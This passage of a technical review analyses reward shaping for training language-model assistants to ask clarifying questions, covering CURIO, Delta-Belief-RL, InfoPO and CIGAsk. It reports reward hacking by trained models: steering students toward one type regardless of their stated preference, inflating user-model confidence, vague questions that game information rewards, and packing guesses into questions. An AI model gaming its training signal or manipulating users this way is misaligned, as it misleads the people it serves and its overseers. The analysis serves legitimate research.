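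This justification has a gap, because conversations end. Adding up the differential accuracy rewards over $N$ turns cancels everything in between:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\big[b_{t+1}(u^*)-b_t(u^*)\big]=b_N(u^*)-b_0(u^*).$$

In the example with four types, the total is $0.90-0.25=0.65$, regardless of how the belief changed in between. The starting belief $b_0(u^*)$ is harmless because the adviser can't change it, but the final belief $b_N(u^*)$ depends on the questions the adviser asked.

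Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derives the general version of this sum, in which shaping adds $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$ to the return of a task that stops in the state $s_N$. In his example, a learner can finish in a state with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, or in one with no reward and a potential of 1,000. Without discounting, the learner gets 110 for the first and 1,000 for the second, so it chooses the state with no reward. The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever the task stops, even if it stops only because time has run out. The last step then cancels the potential the learner has built up. Any other constant would also work without discounting, but with discounting the amount that shaping adds would depend on the length of the task.

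As Wan and colleagues describe it, the policy receives a differential reward for each improvement in the user model, with no deduction at the end. The policy therefore maximises the task reward plus a bonus for the user model's final accuracy. The best policy for this sum can differ from the best policy for the task.

For instance, suppose the adviser has good reason to believe, with a probability of 0.95, that a stranger is an extrovert. Recommending a team sport at once earns 0.95, while asking first earns 0.9 because of the penalty, so the adviser should not ask. With differential accuracy at a weight of 1, asking also earns a bonus of 0.095, because the average belief in the true type rises from $0.95^2+0.05^2=0.905$ to 1. Asking now earns 0.995 in total, so the adviser asks. If the training program deducted the final belief at the end, asking would again earn 0.05 less than answering,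 and the adviser would answer.

Wan and colleagues rely on a theorem from Eck, Soh and colleagues' *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*. POMDPs are decision processes in which part of the state is hidden, as the user's type is here. Eck and colleagues wanted to improve programs that plan only a few steps ahead, by adding information about how good the resulting beliefs are. In that setting the final potential should not be zero, because it stands for everything that happens after the last planned step. As Grześ points out, their proof that the best policy stays the same holds only as the number of steps approaches infinity. A fitness consultation of a few turns is far from that limit. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024) also note, in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, that cutting tasks off after a fixed number of steps introduces a bias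 when potentials are used.

The gap probably does little harm in Exercise Recommendation. A user's type determines the right strategy, so the bonus mostly rewards something the task needs anyway. The gap may even be the main reason the bonus helps. In the example where 80 percent of users are extroverts, the bonus leads the adviser to keep asking before it can use the answers well. If the program took the bonus back at the end, the whole conversation would again be worth 0.7 with the question and 0.8 without it.

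A fully repaid bonus would have no effect under a training method that gives every message in a conversation the same credit. GRPO compares several conversations with the same hidden user. The repaid rewards would add $-b_0(u^*)$ to each conversation's score, and subtracting the group's average would remove it. Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged can help only if the training method uses the timing of the rewards. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows how this works for a class of algorithms that store an estimated value for each action. A learner that receives the shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential built into its estimates, so a good potential is like a good first guess about which situations are promising.

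The best potential would be the optimal value function, which is the expected future reward from each state under a perfect policy, and Canonaco and colleagues give reasons for using it. In the earlier example, the adviser's team sport suits only outdoorsy extroverts, and each question carries a penalty of 0.1. Under perfect play, the expected reward is 0.85 at the start. After an answer about extroversion, the expected future reward averages 0.95, so the question earns a shaping reward of 0.10, which exactly cancels its penalty. Recommending running immediately earns 0.75 but loses the potential of 0.85, a net loss of 0.10. The immediate reward is therefore higher for the better message, even though the question about extroversion is useful only because of the question that follows it.

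Nobody has this function before training, because finding it amounts to solving the task. Accuracy about the user is available from the start and can be used instead, but it can reward useless questions. For example, if the adviser is 80 percent sure that someone is an extrovert, and a question about parties could only move this to 90 or 70 percent, the answer can't change the recommendation. Differential accuracy still gives an average reward of 0.02 for asking the question.

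### When the user's type is only part of the task

Success in Exercise Recommendation depends almost entirely on finding out the user's type. A teacher also has to explain things well, so Wan and colleagues tested CURIO on Education Dialogue too, the simulated lessons built by Shani and colleagues in which each student has a hidden preference for a way of learning. Gemini compared pairs of lessons by different models on how well the teacher adapted to the student's real preference and how good the conversation was overall.

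All the accuracy-based rewards produced significantly more personal lessons than the multi-turn RLHF baseline. Most of the curiosity rewards lowered the quality of the conversation, though the differential ones lowered it less than the plain ones. The exception was differential log-accuracy, whose lessons Gemini rated significantly better in quality than those of the baseline and every other curiosity reward. As in Shani and colleagues' experiment, these ratings came only from a language model.

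The baseline's reward model did not take the individual student into account. The teacher came to favour a style called "role-playing video", which the reward model scored highly even though none of the students preferred it.

Entropy rewards led to a different failure, which Wan and colleagues call "controlling behavior". The teacher did very well with one type of student and badly with the other. In one lesson, a student said they would like to learn through stories, but the teacher insisted on hands-on activities. Wan and colleagues think the policy had learned to make the user model assign every student to the same type. The entropy reward depends only on how certain the user model is, so a wrong prediction is rewarded as much as an equally certain correct one.

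To illustrate the temptation, suppose half the students prefer stories and half prefer hands-on work, and the user model starts by giving each type a probability of 0.5. One teacher asks what the student likes, which raises the probability of the student's true type to 0.95. Another talks enthusiastically about experiments until the user model gives hands-on work a probability of 0.95, whatever the student actually prefers. The table gives the total differential rewards.

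| Reward | Teacher who asks | Teacher who steers, hands-on student | Teacher who steers, story student | Steering on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0 |
| Log-accuracy (bits) | 0.93 | 0.93 | −3.32 | −1.20 |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The entropy reward is the same whether the teacher steers the student toward a preference or asks which one they have. Steering may be easier to learn, since the teacher can say the same thing to every student and needn't adapt to the reply. The accuracy-based rewards use the student's real preference, and Wan and colleagues report that these rewards largely solved the problem.

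Even with the true type in the formula, a policy can increase its reward for plain or differential accuracy by making the user model overconfident. Suppose the conversation so far makes it 80 percent likely that a student prefers hands-on work, and the user model assigns exactly that probability. Its average accuracy is 0.68. If the teacher then says, "You're clearly a hands-on learner", and the user model raises that probability to 100 percent, its accuracy will be 1 for four students in five and 0 for the fifth. The average rises by 0.12 to 0.8, although the teacher has learned nothing new about the student.

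Log-accuracy removes this incentive. In the same situation, pushing the belief from 0.80 to 0.99 would lower log-accuracy by about 0.6 bits on average, because the loss with the fifth student outweighs the small gains with the other four. Average log-accuracy is highest when the user model's confidence matches the evidence, so the teacher can raise it only by obtaining better evidence or correcting a badly calibrated user model. This might be one reason why the lessons trained with differential log-accuracy had the highest quality, since a teacher who keeps telling students what they are like would probably make the conversation worse.

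## How can training credit the one question that helped?

CURIO rewards a question when it raises the probability that a user model assigns to the user's true type, so the method requires a list of possible types in advance. Such a list is easy to write for a handful of exercise strategies, but most requests don't come with one. Three methods from 2026 avoid the list by comparing the probability of some piece of text with and without the user's reply. They reward the question if the reply changed that probability.

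GRPO gives the fitness adviser's useless question about occupation the same credit as the useful one about company, and all three try to correct this error. *ECHO* (2026) argues that credit should depend on how useful the new evidence is given what the agent already believes, rather than on whether the question appeared in a successful conversation.

*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (Auzina, Strüber and colleagues, 2026) presents Delta-Belief-RL. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of the same name. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li and colleagues) presents CIGAsk.

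| Method | What the reply has to change | Whose probabilities | What training has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta-Belief-RL | The probability of the right answer | The current policy's | The right answer |
| InfoPO | The probability of the policy's next message | The current policy's | Only the outcome reward |
| CIGAsk | The probability of the right answer | A frozen model's | The right answer, and whether the request is ambiguous |

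### Rewarding a rise in the policy's own belief

Delta-Belief-RL trains on Twenty Questions, in which the policy has 20 turns to find a secret word. After each reply, the training program appends a short prompt about the secret to the conversation and reads off the probability $b_t$ that the policy gives to the correct word. The reward for the turn is

$$r_t=r_{\text{end}}+\lambda\max(\log b_t-\log b_{t-1},\,0)+r_{\text{pen}},$$

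where $r_{\text{end}}$ is the outcome reward, $\lambda=0.1$, and $r_{\text{pen}}$ is a penalty for using turns and for repeated or invalid questions. The middle term is CURIO's differential log-accuracy with two changes. The policy serves as its own user model, and falls in belief count as zero.

Suppose the fitness adviser gives the right exercise a probability of 0.5, and the answer about company raises this to 0.9. The gain is $\ln 1.8\approx 0.59$ nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits), so the question earns 0.059 on top of the shared outcome reward. The question about occupation leaves the probability at 0.5, so it earns only the shared reward. GRPO then compares rewards turn by turn. For example, it compares the reward for the third question in one conversation with those for the third questions in 15 others about the same word. This comparison is rough, because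 an excellent first question leaves less to learn by the third turn.

Before training, Auzina and colleagues checked that the signal tracks progress. They had Qwen3 models read games played by DeepSeek-V3.2, and found that the models' belief in the secret word rose more in successful games. They also drew eight candidate questions at each turn and kept the one whose answer raised the belief most, which improved success rates for every model they tried. This selection requires knowing the secret word, so it can't be used in a real game.

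The table gives success rates on words that did not occur in training.

| Training | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9.97% | 13.34% |
| SFT, then RL with the outcome reward | 16.54% | 24.36% |
| SFT, then Delta-Belief-RL | 24.80% | 33.72% |

Elsewhere the paper gives the last figure as 35.65 percent. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model without this training, reached 14.35 percent. The outcome-only version also had a penalty for long games, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers allowed 50 turns instead of 20, the 4B model's lead over outcome-only RL grew to 26 percentage points.

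Some of the improvement may come from better guessing. The judge model ended the game as soon as a question mentioned the secret word, so a player could ask whether the secret was a fruit "such as" an apple, a banana or a grape, and make three guesses in one question. Auzina and colleagues acknowledge that their model learned to do this. The other models played by the same rules, but the trick makes it harder to tell how much the questions improved. In a game about guessing a person's home city, where automatic checks ruled out naming several cities at once, the 4B model still led outcome-only RL by 12.6 points.

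Ignoring falls in belief also inflates the reward for unhelpful questions. The useless question about parties moves the adviser's belief that someone is an extrovert from 80 percent to 90 or 70. It would earn about 0.03 nats on average if falls counted, but earns 0.11, more than three times as much, when falls are set to zero. A question whose answers moved the belief up and down at random would also earn a positive reward. Yet training went noticeably worse when Auzina and colleagues counted falls in full, because large negative rewards could outweigh the outcome reward.

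### Three questions for a stranger

Auzina and colleagues then tested whether skills from Twenty Questions carry over to personal advice. They took the task from STaR-GATE, generated 1,000 new test cases with invented people, and allowed three turns for questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 played each person and graded the final answer from 1 to 10. Without any training on this task, the Delta-Belief-RL models scored up to 15 percent higher than the alternatives.

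One of the invented people is Keshav, a solitary taxidermist in Mumbai who wants a budget. The Delta-Belief-RL model asked about his income and expenses, his goals for the next year or two, and how much he could save each month. The outcome-only model asked whether his goal was long-term, then whether it concerned retirement, then whether it concerned insurance. The SFT-only model asked about his main goal, then used both remaining questions to ask how long he would stay in his apartment.

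These differences are what one would hope for, but they come from a single conversation that the researchers picked. The grader also judged how well an answer fitted the person's background, so, as in STaR-GATE's own test, a reference to Keshav's hidden ledger could raise the score without improving his budget. The reward itself would be hard to use for his request, because many different budgets would suit him, whereas Twenty Questions has one right answer. Auzina and colleagues note that training towards a single reference answer may make a model's answers less varied.

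### Rewarding a change in what the policy does next

InfoPO's turn-level reward needs no right answer. After the user's reply $x_t$ to the message $a_t$, the policy writes its next message, with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_L$. The training program then scores that same message twice, once with the reply in view and once with the text "No information found." ($\varnothing$) in its place:

$$r_t^{\text{info}}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big[\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid h_t,a_t,x_t,y_{<k})-\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid h_t,a_t,\varnothing,y_{<k})\Big].$$

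If the adviser recommends running after the stranger says they prefer to be alone, the question about company earns a high reward when that recommendation would have been much less likely without the reply. This scoring needs no extra conversations, but training took about 1.6 times as long on average.

The reward does not distinguish between using a reply and merely mentioning it. Suppose the stranger is a plumber, and the adviser's next message begins "Since you're a plumber". With 16 equally likely occupations, seeing the reply raises the log-probability of the word "plumber" by $\ln 16\approx 2.8$ nats. The reply about company raises the log-probability of the right exercise by at most $\ln 2\approx 0.7$ nats. If the messages are equally long, the question about occupation would earn at least four times as much reward. This is the same mistake as choosing questions by how much they reveal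 about the person.

InfoPO limits this risk by giving the information reward less weight when the outcomes are informative. GRPO computes one advantage from the outcomes and another from the information rewards, and InfoPO combines them as

$$\hat A=A^{\text{outcome}}+\beta\,\sigma\!\left(-\frac{s}{T}\right)A^{\text{info}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the outcome rewards in a group of five conversations, and $\beta$ and $T$ are constants. If all five conversations fail, $s$ is zero and the outcomes teach the model nothing. The gate $\sigma(-s/T)$ is then at its maximum of 0.5. This happened often at the start of training, in 31 to 42 percent of groups on two of the benchmarks and in 76 to 81 percent on the third.

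How far the gate closes depends on $T$. If two of five conversations receive a reward of 1 and the other three receive 0, $s$ is about 0.49. Kong and colleagues set $T$ to 0.5 on two benchmarks, where these outcomes lower the gate only to 0.27, so the information reward keeps more than half of its maximum weight. They set $T$ to 0.05 on the third benchmark, where the same outcomes lower the gate almost to zero.

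They trained two Qwen models without prior SFT. The benchmarks were the eight UserRL environments, a programming task with missing specifications (ColBench), and long customer-service tasks (τ²-Bench). "Other RL" in the table is the best result from three other RL methods for each row.

| Score | 7B: untrained | 7B: other RL | 7B: InfoPO | 4B: untrained | 4B: other RL | 4B: InfoPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
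| Clarifying vague requests | 1.254 | 1.826 | 1.892 | 1.660 | 1.732 | 1.862 |
| Programs that pass every test | 0.140 | 0.352 | 0.426 | 0.153 | 0.361 | 0.439 |
| Customer service, retail | 0.131 | 0.175 | 0.188 | 0.225 | 0.234 | 0.244 |
| Average of all 13 scores | 0.267 | 0.410 | 0.455 | 0.326 | 0.416 | 0.481 |

The advantage was clearest in programming and small in customer service. Training did not include the clarification environment, so the higher scores there suggest that the skill transfers, although the other RL methods also produced most of the 7B model's improvement. The overall average is a crude measure because the clarification score can exceed 1, which gives it more weight than the others.

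Without the outcome reward, the average fell to 0.312 for the 7B model and 0.319 for the 4B model. This left the 4B model slightly worse than before training, so learning to get replies that change its next message did not help on its own. Removing only the gate gave averages of 0.400 and 0.425.

### How much must the replies reveal?

Kong and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the information needed for success. Suppose a user has one of $M$ equally likely intents, and the assistant may pick the wrong one with a probability of at most $\delta$. By Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the assistant's messages must carry at least

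$$\log_2 M-H(\delta)-\delta\log_2(M-1)$$

bits about the intent, where $H(\delta)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $\delta$. For 16 intents and a 10 percent error rate, this is $4-0.47-0.39=3.14$ bits. All of that information has to come from the user's replies. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so the assistant needs at least four such questions.

Three yes-or-no answers have only eight possible combinations, so they can identify at most half of the 16 intents. An assistant limited to three turns therefore has to ask open questions, such as what the user hopes to achieve, because their answers can carry more than one bit.

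Kong and colleagues state this bound for the total InfoPO reward, but that version doesn't hold in general. Suppose an adviser always asks the same four yes-or-no questions in the same order, and the answers together identify one of 16 exercises. The first three answers don't affect the next message, which is always the same question, so these questions earn no reward. Only the fourth answer changes what comes next, and it earns a reward of one bit. The adviser always identifies the right exercise with a total reward of one bit, but the bound would require four. The proof fails because it leaves out the influence of earlier replies on later messages.

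This means InfoPO's information reward gives no credit for an answer that the assistant remembers and uses two turns later. Only the outcome reward can credit such an answer, and it credits the whole conversation.

A related theorem equates the average reward with the mutual information between the user's reply and the next message, if the score without the reply is an average over everything the user might have said. The placeholder text only approximates this average. Kong and colleagues tried three other placeholders, including random tokens, and the mean reward changed by at most 6.4 percent. The placeholder's wording therefore matters little, but the approximation could still be poor.

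### Can the model earn the reward with vague questions?

An open question such as "Could you tell me more?" might bring a long reply that greatly changes the next message without supplying any information needed for the task. To see whether InfoPO encourages such questions, Kong and colleagues compared them with targeted questions, which ask for a predefined item such as an order number.

| Measure | InfoPO | InfoPO without the gate |
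|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the top tenth of turns by information reward | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Vague open questions among the same turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Correlation of information reward with response length | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Average number of turns | 10.4 | 13.5 |

With the gate, the highest rewards mostly went to targeted questions, and this advantage remained among turns with responses of similar length. Without the gate, vague questions were almost as common as targeted ones among the turns with the highest rewards, and they earned more on average. So the information reward on its own invites this form of reward hacking, and the outcome reward limits the problem only if it is weighted heavily enough.

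The test has no category for questions that are specific but irrelevant. A question counted as targeted only if it asked for something on the list of items relevant to the task, and as vague only if it named nothing in particular. "What do you do for a living?" is neither when the task is to recommend exercise. More than a quarter of the highest-reward turns under InfoPO fit neither category, and the results don't show how many of them were specific but irrelevant questions.

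### Rewarding when to ask as well as what to ask

CIGAsk uses the right answer $y^*$, as Delta-Belief-RL does, but takes its probability from a frozen model $P_{\text{ref}}$ that training never updates:

$$\mathrm{IG}_t=\log P_{\text{ref}}(y^*\mid h_t,a_t,x_t)-\log P_{\text{ref}}(y^*\mid h_t,a_t,\varnothing).$$

The training program limits this gain to between −0.5 and 2 nats, multiplies it by 0.3, and credits it only to the question. Unlike in Delta-Belief-RL, a fall in probability therefore lowers the question's reward, but the −0.5 limit keeps a single bad reply from dominating.

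In one example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount", and the table lists figures for 2018 and 2019. A prompted model asked for more context, the user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong total. The CIGAsk model asked which period the user meant and then gave the right figure. The reply "as of December 31, 2019" makes that figure more probable, while repeating the request does not, so the gain in probability is larger for the CIGAsk model's question.

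A conversation without questions has no gain to reward, so rewarding gain can't teach a model to start asking them. CIGAsk therefore adds a bonus at the end of the conversation, based on whether the query is labeled ambiguous or clear.

| Query | The model asked | The model did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Suppose the model thinks a query is ambiguous with probability $p$. Asking earns an average bonus of $0.6p-0.3$, and not asking earns $-0.3p$, so based on the bonus alone, the model should ask whenever $p$ is above one third. The threshold would be one half if not asking about a clear query also earned +0.3, so the lack of that reward encourages the model to ask more often.

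Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model this way on PACIFIC, a collection of questions about financial reports, with GPT-4o as the simulated user. The table shows the effect of removing each reward. For the last row, they computed the gain with the policy being trained instead of the frozen model.

| Training | F1 | F1 when the model asked | Asked if ambiguous | Asked if clear |
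|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.581 | – | 0% | 0% |
| RL with neither reward | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| RL with the gain only | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| RL with the bonus only | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| CIGAsk with a moving reference | 0.607 | 0.359 | 23.3% | 9.8% |

The SFT model never asked a question in testing, even though it was trained on clarifying conversations. The bonus reward did the most to make the model ask, and the gain reward seems to have made its questions more useful. Each reward raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.06, whether or not the other was used.

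These differences come from single training runs, and another result suggests that runs vary a good deal. With a bonus of 0.1 or 0.5 instead of 0.3, F1 was about 0.70, below the 0.736 reached with no bonus. There is no obvious reason why a small bonus and a large one would both lower F1 while a medium one raises it. Repeated runs would show whether the separate effects of the gain and the bonus are real.

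Only about 16 percent of PACIFIC's queries are ambiguous, so although the model asked for clarification on just 26 percent of clear queries, roughly three in five of the queries it asked about were clear. The method does not seem to make this much over-asking inevitable, because a Gemma model trained in the same way asked for clarification on 81.3 percent of ambiguous queries and only 3.1 percent of clear ones.

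### Should the reference model stay frozen?

Delta-Belief-RL and InfoPO measure the effect of a reply with the same model that is being trained. Li and colleagues object that the reward for the same question then drifts as the model is updated. *EDIT* (2026), which trains models to grade exam answers, warns that a policy might also increase its reward by shifting the beliefs that training measures, instead of doing the task better. For instance, the fitness adviser could learn to start with less confidence in the right exercise, which would make every reply appear to help more.

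*A²TGPO* (2026) describes a partial safeguard for rewards based on the policy's own probabilities. The training program treats each reward as a fixed number when it computes the update, so the update can't raise the reward by lowering the policy's starting confidence. The rewards can still drift as the policy changes.

In *CIGPO*, Dou (2026) prefers a frozen model because it avoids drift, makes the scores reproducible, and is already available in versions of GRPO that penalise diverging from a reference model. Dou trained a small model to choose which documents to read before answering a question. Plain GRPO reached an F1 of 0.430 and then collapsed until every output was in the wrong format. When each document was rewarded by its gain under the frozen model, F1 rose to 0.518. Because the comparison is with plain GRPO, it supports rewarding individual turns more than it supports freezing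 the model.

The most direct evidence is the last row of the CIGAsk table, where F1 with a moving reference was 0.607, below both the 0.795 with a frozen reference and the 0.744 without any gain. Auzina and colleagues, by contrast, got noticeably worse training when the reference was a lagged copy of the policy than when it was the current policy. But they blame large and often negative rewards, and the current policy also did badly when they counted falls in belief in full. Their result is therefore better evidence about ignoring falls than about which model to use as the reference.

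There is also a good reason to use the current policy, because a question's usefulness depends on what the asker already knows, as Auzina and colleagues point out. If the adviser has learned during training that a torn meniscus rules out basketball, a frozen copy may not have learned this. The copy's probabilities would then stay the same when the user mentions the injury, and the question that prompted the answer would receive no credit.

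*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) bounds a similar error for a method that credits a decision by letting a frozen policy finish the task. Suppose the frozen and current policies differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in the probability of any set of next messages, $L$ decisions remain, and the final score lies between 0 and 1. The estimated advantage of one action over another can then be wrong by at most $2L\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and three decisions left, the bound is 0.3, and an error that large could easily reverse the ranking of two questions. This is the worst case, but it shows why the frozen policy should not go too long without an update.

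The method therefore refreshes its frozen policy at every outer iteration. *Dr. Free* (2026), which trains search agents, makes a similar compromise by freezing the reference within each iteration and then replacing it with the latest trained model. Another option is to measure the drift. *EDIT* found that its trained policy's beliefs stayed very close to the frozen model's, with an average KL divergence of 0.026. Freezing does little harm when the drift is this small.

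### When information does not improve the outcome

All three methods reward a change in belief or action, which is only a proxy for a better outcome, and neither kind of reference model solves this problem. A reward based on log-probability does not account for what is at stake, so it can undervalue a question like the one about a bad knee, which rarely changes the advice but prevents serious harm when it does.

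The gain from a single reply also depends on luck, since a good question can get a misleading answer. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compared rewarding the gain from the actual answer with rewarding the average gain over possible answers. In a game of guessing animals, rewarding the average raised the success rate from 34.0 to 43.3 percent. It also helped with plants and countries, but lowered the success rate with celebrities from 23.3 to 17.3 percent. Averaging is practical when a program can list the possible secrets and answers, but a stranger's possible personal circumstances are much harder to list.

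Some questions are useful mainly because of what they let the assistant ask next. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) therefore rewards each question for the information it gains immediately and adds an estimate of how well the rest of the conversation will go. A question that makes no progress gets no information reward and is also penalized for using a turn.

The weight of the information reward also matters. Training collapsed when Auzina and colleagues set theirs to 0.5 or more, and InfoPO did much worse with $\beta=2$ than with values between 0.1 and 0.5. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) rewards medical questions for reducing uncertainty about a patient's condition. It warns that the model may still gather too little information if the weight is too low, and may question patients excessively if it is too high. The method is inspired by potential-based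 shaping, but the paper does not claim that the best policy always stays the same, and it excludes the information reward from every evaluation score.

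## Why do trained models keep asking about irrelevant personal details?

Researchers have documented several kinds of over-asking after training, but few have counted irrelevant personal questions specifically. The most detailed record is in *IntentRL*, where Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to question users before another program researches and writes a long report for them. They first trained the model with GRPO, one turn at a time, on dialogues written by a stronger model. With a simulated user, the trained model asked good questions at first, then drifted off topic and repeated itself, even after the user objected.

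Luo and colleagues then added the model's own conversations to the training data and penalized repeated and irrelevant questions. The table shows how each version did on 50 test requests with nine questions each.

| Training | Questions that matched something the user wanted | Share of the user's wishes covered |
|---|---|---|
| Written dialogues only | 22.9% | 20.3% |
| Own conversations added, no penalties | 12.7% | 15.8% |
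| Own conversations added, with penalties | 36.4% | 27.5% |

(One sentence in the paper swaps the two measures, but only this reading fits the numbers.) Without the penalties, 57 of 450 questions matched a wish, fewer than before the model's own conversations were added to the data. All three versions had the same quality score on the written dialogues, 2.43, so a test without a live user would not have revealed the problem. A question that matched no wish may still have been useful, and the wishes were about the report rather than the user's private life.

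In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured over-asking in five existing models. They removed details from office, programming and tool-use tasks, let the agents question a simulated user, and had a judge model label the questions. A question is redundant if the agent has already asked it or already has the answer. It is unnecessary if it concerns information that the researchers did not remove or that the task clearly states. Over-clarification includes both kinds of question, as well as asking many questions to little effect. Among runs with at least one question, the judge found over-clarification in 38 percent for GPT-5.2, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, 12 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

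The same judge found too little clarification in 21 to 31 percent of those runs, so a model can ask needless questions and still miss the important ones. The rates of unnecessary questions probably leave out some irrelevant ones, because the judge's detailed instructions count a question as unnecessary only if the task already contains the answer. A question about the user's job wouldn't count if the task was about a spreadsheet and didn't mention the job. Pu and colleagues also didn't train any models, so their figures don't show what multi-turn RL adds.

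Training can also make models ask too little. M R and colleagues found that their trained models did not cover all the information when they could decide how much to ask. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), one GRPO run produced a model that answered after one question in 84 percent of the cases that needed two or three.

Researchers have observed that simulated users who are too helpful can cause models to ask poor questions. They have also found that some rewards for knowledge of the user lengthen conversations, though not specifically through irrelevant personal questions. Three other explanations are inferences from how training works: irrelevant questions may share the credit for successful conversations, models may copy habits from intake forms, and they may memorise the users they train with.

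### Credit for a useless opening

An outcome reward gives every question in a successful conversation the same credit. If an irrelevant question doesn't affect the outcome, any undeserved credit should average out over many conversations. That would explain why the question persists, but not why it becomes more common. It can become more common if the model tends to ask something useful afterwards.

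Suppose half of the fitness adviser's users are extroverts, and there is no penalty for asking questions. At first, the adviser guesses immediately in 60 percent of conversations and earns 0.5 on average. In 30 percent it asks about the user's occupation and then whether the user likes company, and in 10 percent it asks only about company. Both ways of asking earn 1, so training makes both more common. If their ratio stays at three to one, the adviser ends up opening with the occupation question 75 percent of the time. Its recommendations are then always right, so GRPO has no differences in reward left to learn from.

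A penalty of 0.1 per question doesn't correct this immediately. Conversations that open by asking about the user's occupation now earn 0.8, above the overall average of 0.63, so training still reinforces the useless question. It starts to become rarer only when the average rises above 0.8.

This mechanism follows from the arithmetic, but it only operates if the model already tends to ask irrelevant questions and has turns to spare. According to *SpeakRL* (2025), it is uncertain whether simple outcome rewards can teach models to consistently ask meaningful clarifying questions. Such rewards also don't always cause over-asking, since the CIGAsk model rarely asked about clear queries when trained without its two extra rewards.

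### Rewarding facts that the task does not need

A reward for learning about the user can favour asking about occupation over asking about personality, because occupation has more possible answers. How much this matters depends on how training measures knowledge of the user. In CURIO's exercise task, the user model predicts which type a person belongs to, so a fact with no bearing on the type should earn little. If the model instead had to predict all 20 attributes, with equal credit for each, the 15 irrelevant ones would account for three quarters of the available reward.

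A training program can include irrelevant personal details by accident. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to question customers of a shop, and rewarded it when the answers made the customer's full goal more probable. The original descriptions of these goals included personality traits, such as "messy, creative, outgoing, rigid, cautious" for a customer who wanted to exchange a light bulb and an office chair. Deng and colleagues removed the traits because they could distract small models. If they had left the traits in, the model could have earned a reward for asking whether the customer was outgoing, even though the answer was irrelevant to the exchange.

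The observed failures are less specific than asking about irrelevant personal details. CURIO's plain accuracy rewards made conversations longer, and InfoPO without its gate gave high rewards to many vague questions.

Wan and colleagues also see a benefit in encouraging people to share personal ideas, because it can make an open-ended conversation more enjoyable. In such a conversation, a question about someone's job may be worth asking even if it contributes nothing to a recommendation. In a three-turn fitness consultation, however, it takes a turn that could have gone to a question about injuries.

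### A simulated user who is too helpful

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to assist an agent that handles shop orders, and also tested it on flight bookings. After each action by the agent, the model could ask the customer one question. As in Delta-Belief-RL, the reward was the change in the policy's own log-probability of the customer's goal, but it was averaged over the goal's tokens and counted decreases as well as increases. One customer wanted to exchange black sneakers for grey ones. Asking her to confirm this earned −0.05, because she only repeated what the model already knew. The model earned 0.65 for asking how she wanted to pay, because she gave her gift card number.

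In early experiments, Deng and colleagues used the benchmark's cooperative simulated customer, which was instructed to reveal information gradually. When the model asked "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", the customer responded by revealing the next part of the goal. The model soon learned to keep asking vague questions like this, which earned high rewards in training but failed in more complex situations that required precise questions.

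The fitness adviser could learn the same habit. Suppose the simulated stranger answers every "Anything else?" with one of the five facts that determine the right exercise. Asking it three times would reveal three useful facts, as many as an expert could get by asking about each one directly. Three specific questions about randomly chosen attributes would reveal only 0.75 useful facts on average. The adviser would therefore gain nothing by learning which facts matter, but a real stranger may not know to mention an old knee injury.

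Deng and colleagues replaced the customer with a stricter one for training. It answers vague questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked", or asks the model to be more specific. It gives information only if the question is directly relevant to the current step. If the model asks for something that isn't in the customer's instructions, the customer says it doesn't remember. It replies "Who are you talking to?" if the model outputs placeholder text instead of a question.

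The table gives success rates when the model assisted a Qwen3-8B agent. The test used the original, more helpful customer.

| Model asking the questions | Shop | Airline | Average | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a judge model's ratings | 18.3% | 8.0% | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Trained on the information reward | 18.3% | 17.3% | 17.8% | 1.3 |

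The clearest change is the fall from 4.2 questions to 1.3. The improvements in success are small. The test had only 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, so a gain of 3 points on the airline tasks is between one and two tasks. Success also had little room to improve, because this agent succeeded only 18 percent of the time even when the customer explained everything at the start. Across five agents, the trained model raised average success from 23.6 to 27.3 percent.

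Deng and colleagues describe the collapse into vague questions but give no scores for the model trained with the helpful customer. Their results therefore support the method as a whole but don't show how much of the improvement came from the stricter customer.

The strict customer has rules for vague and irrelevant questions, but it doesn't simulate embarrassment, distrust or boredom. A real person who has to tell a fitness app their income before getting any advice may refuse, lie or leave. With the strict customer, the model gets a reward of roughly zero for asking an irrelevant personal question.

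### Reward hacking in medical conversations

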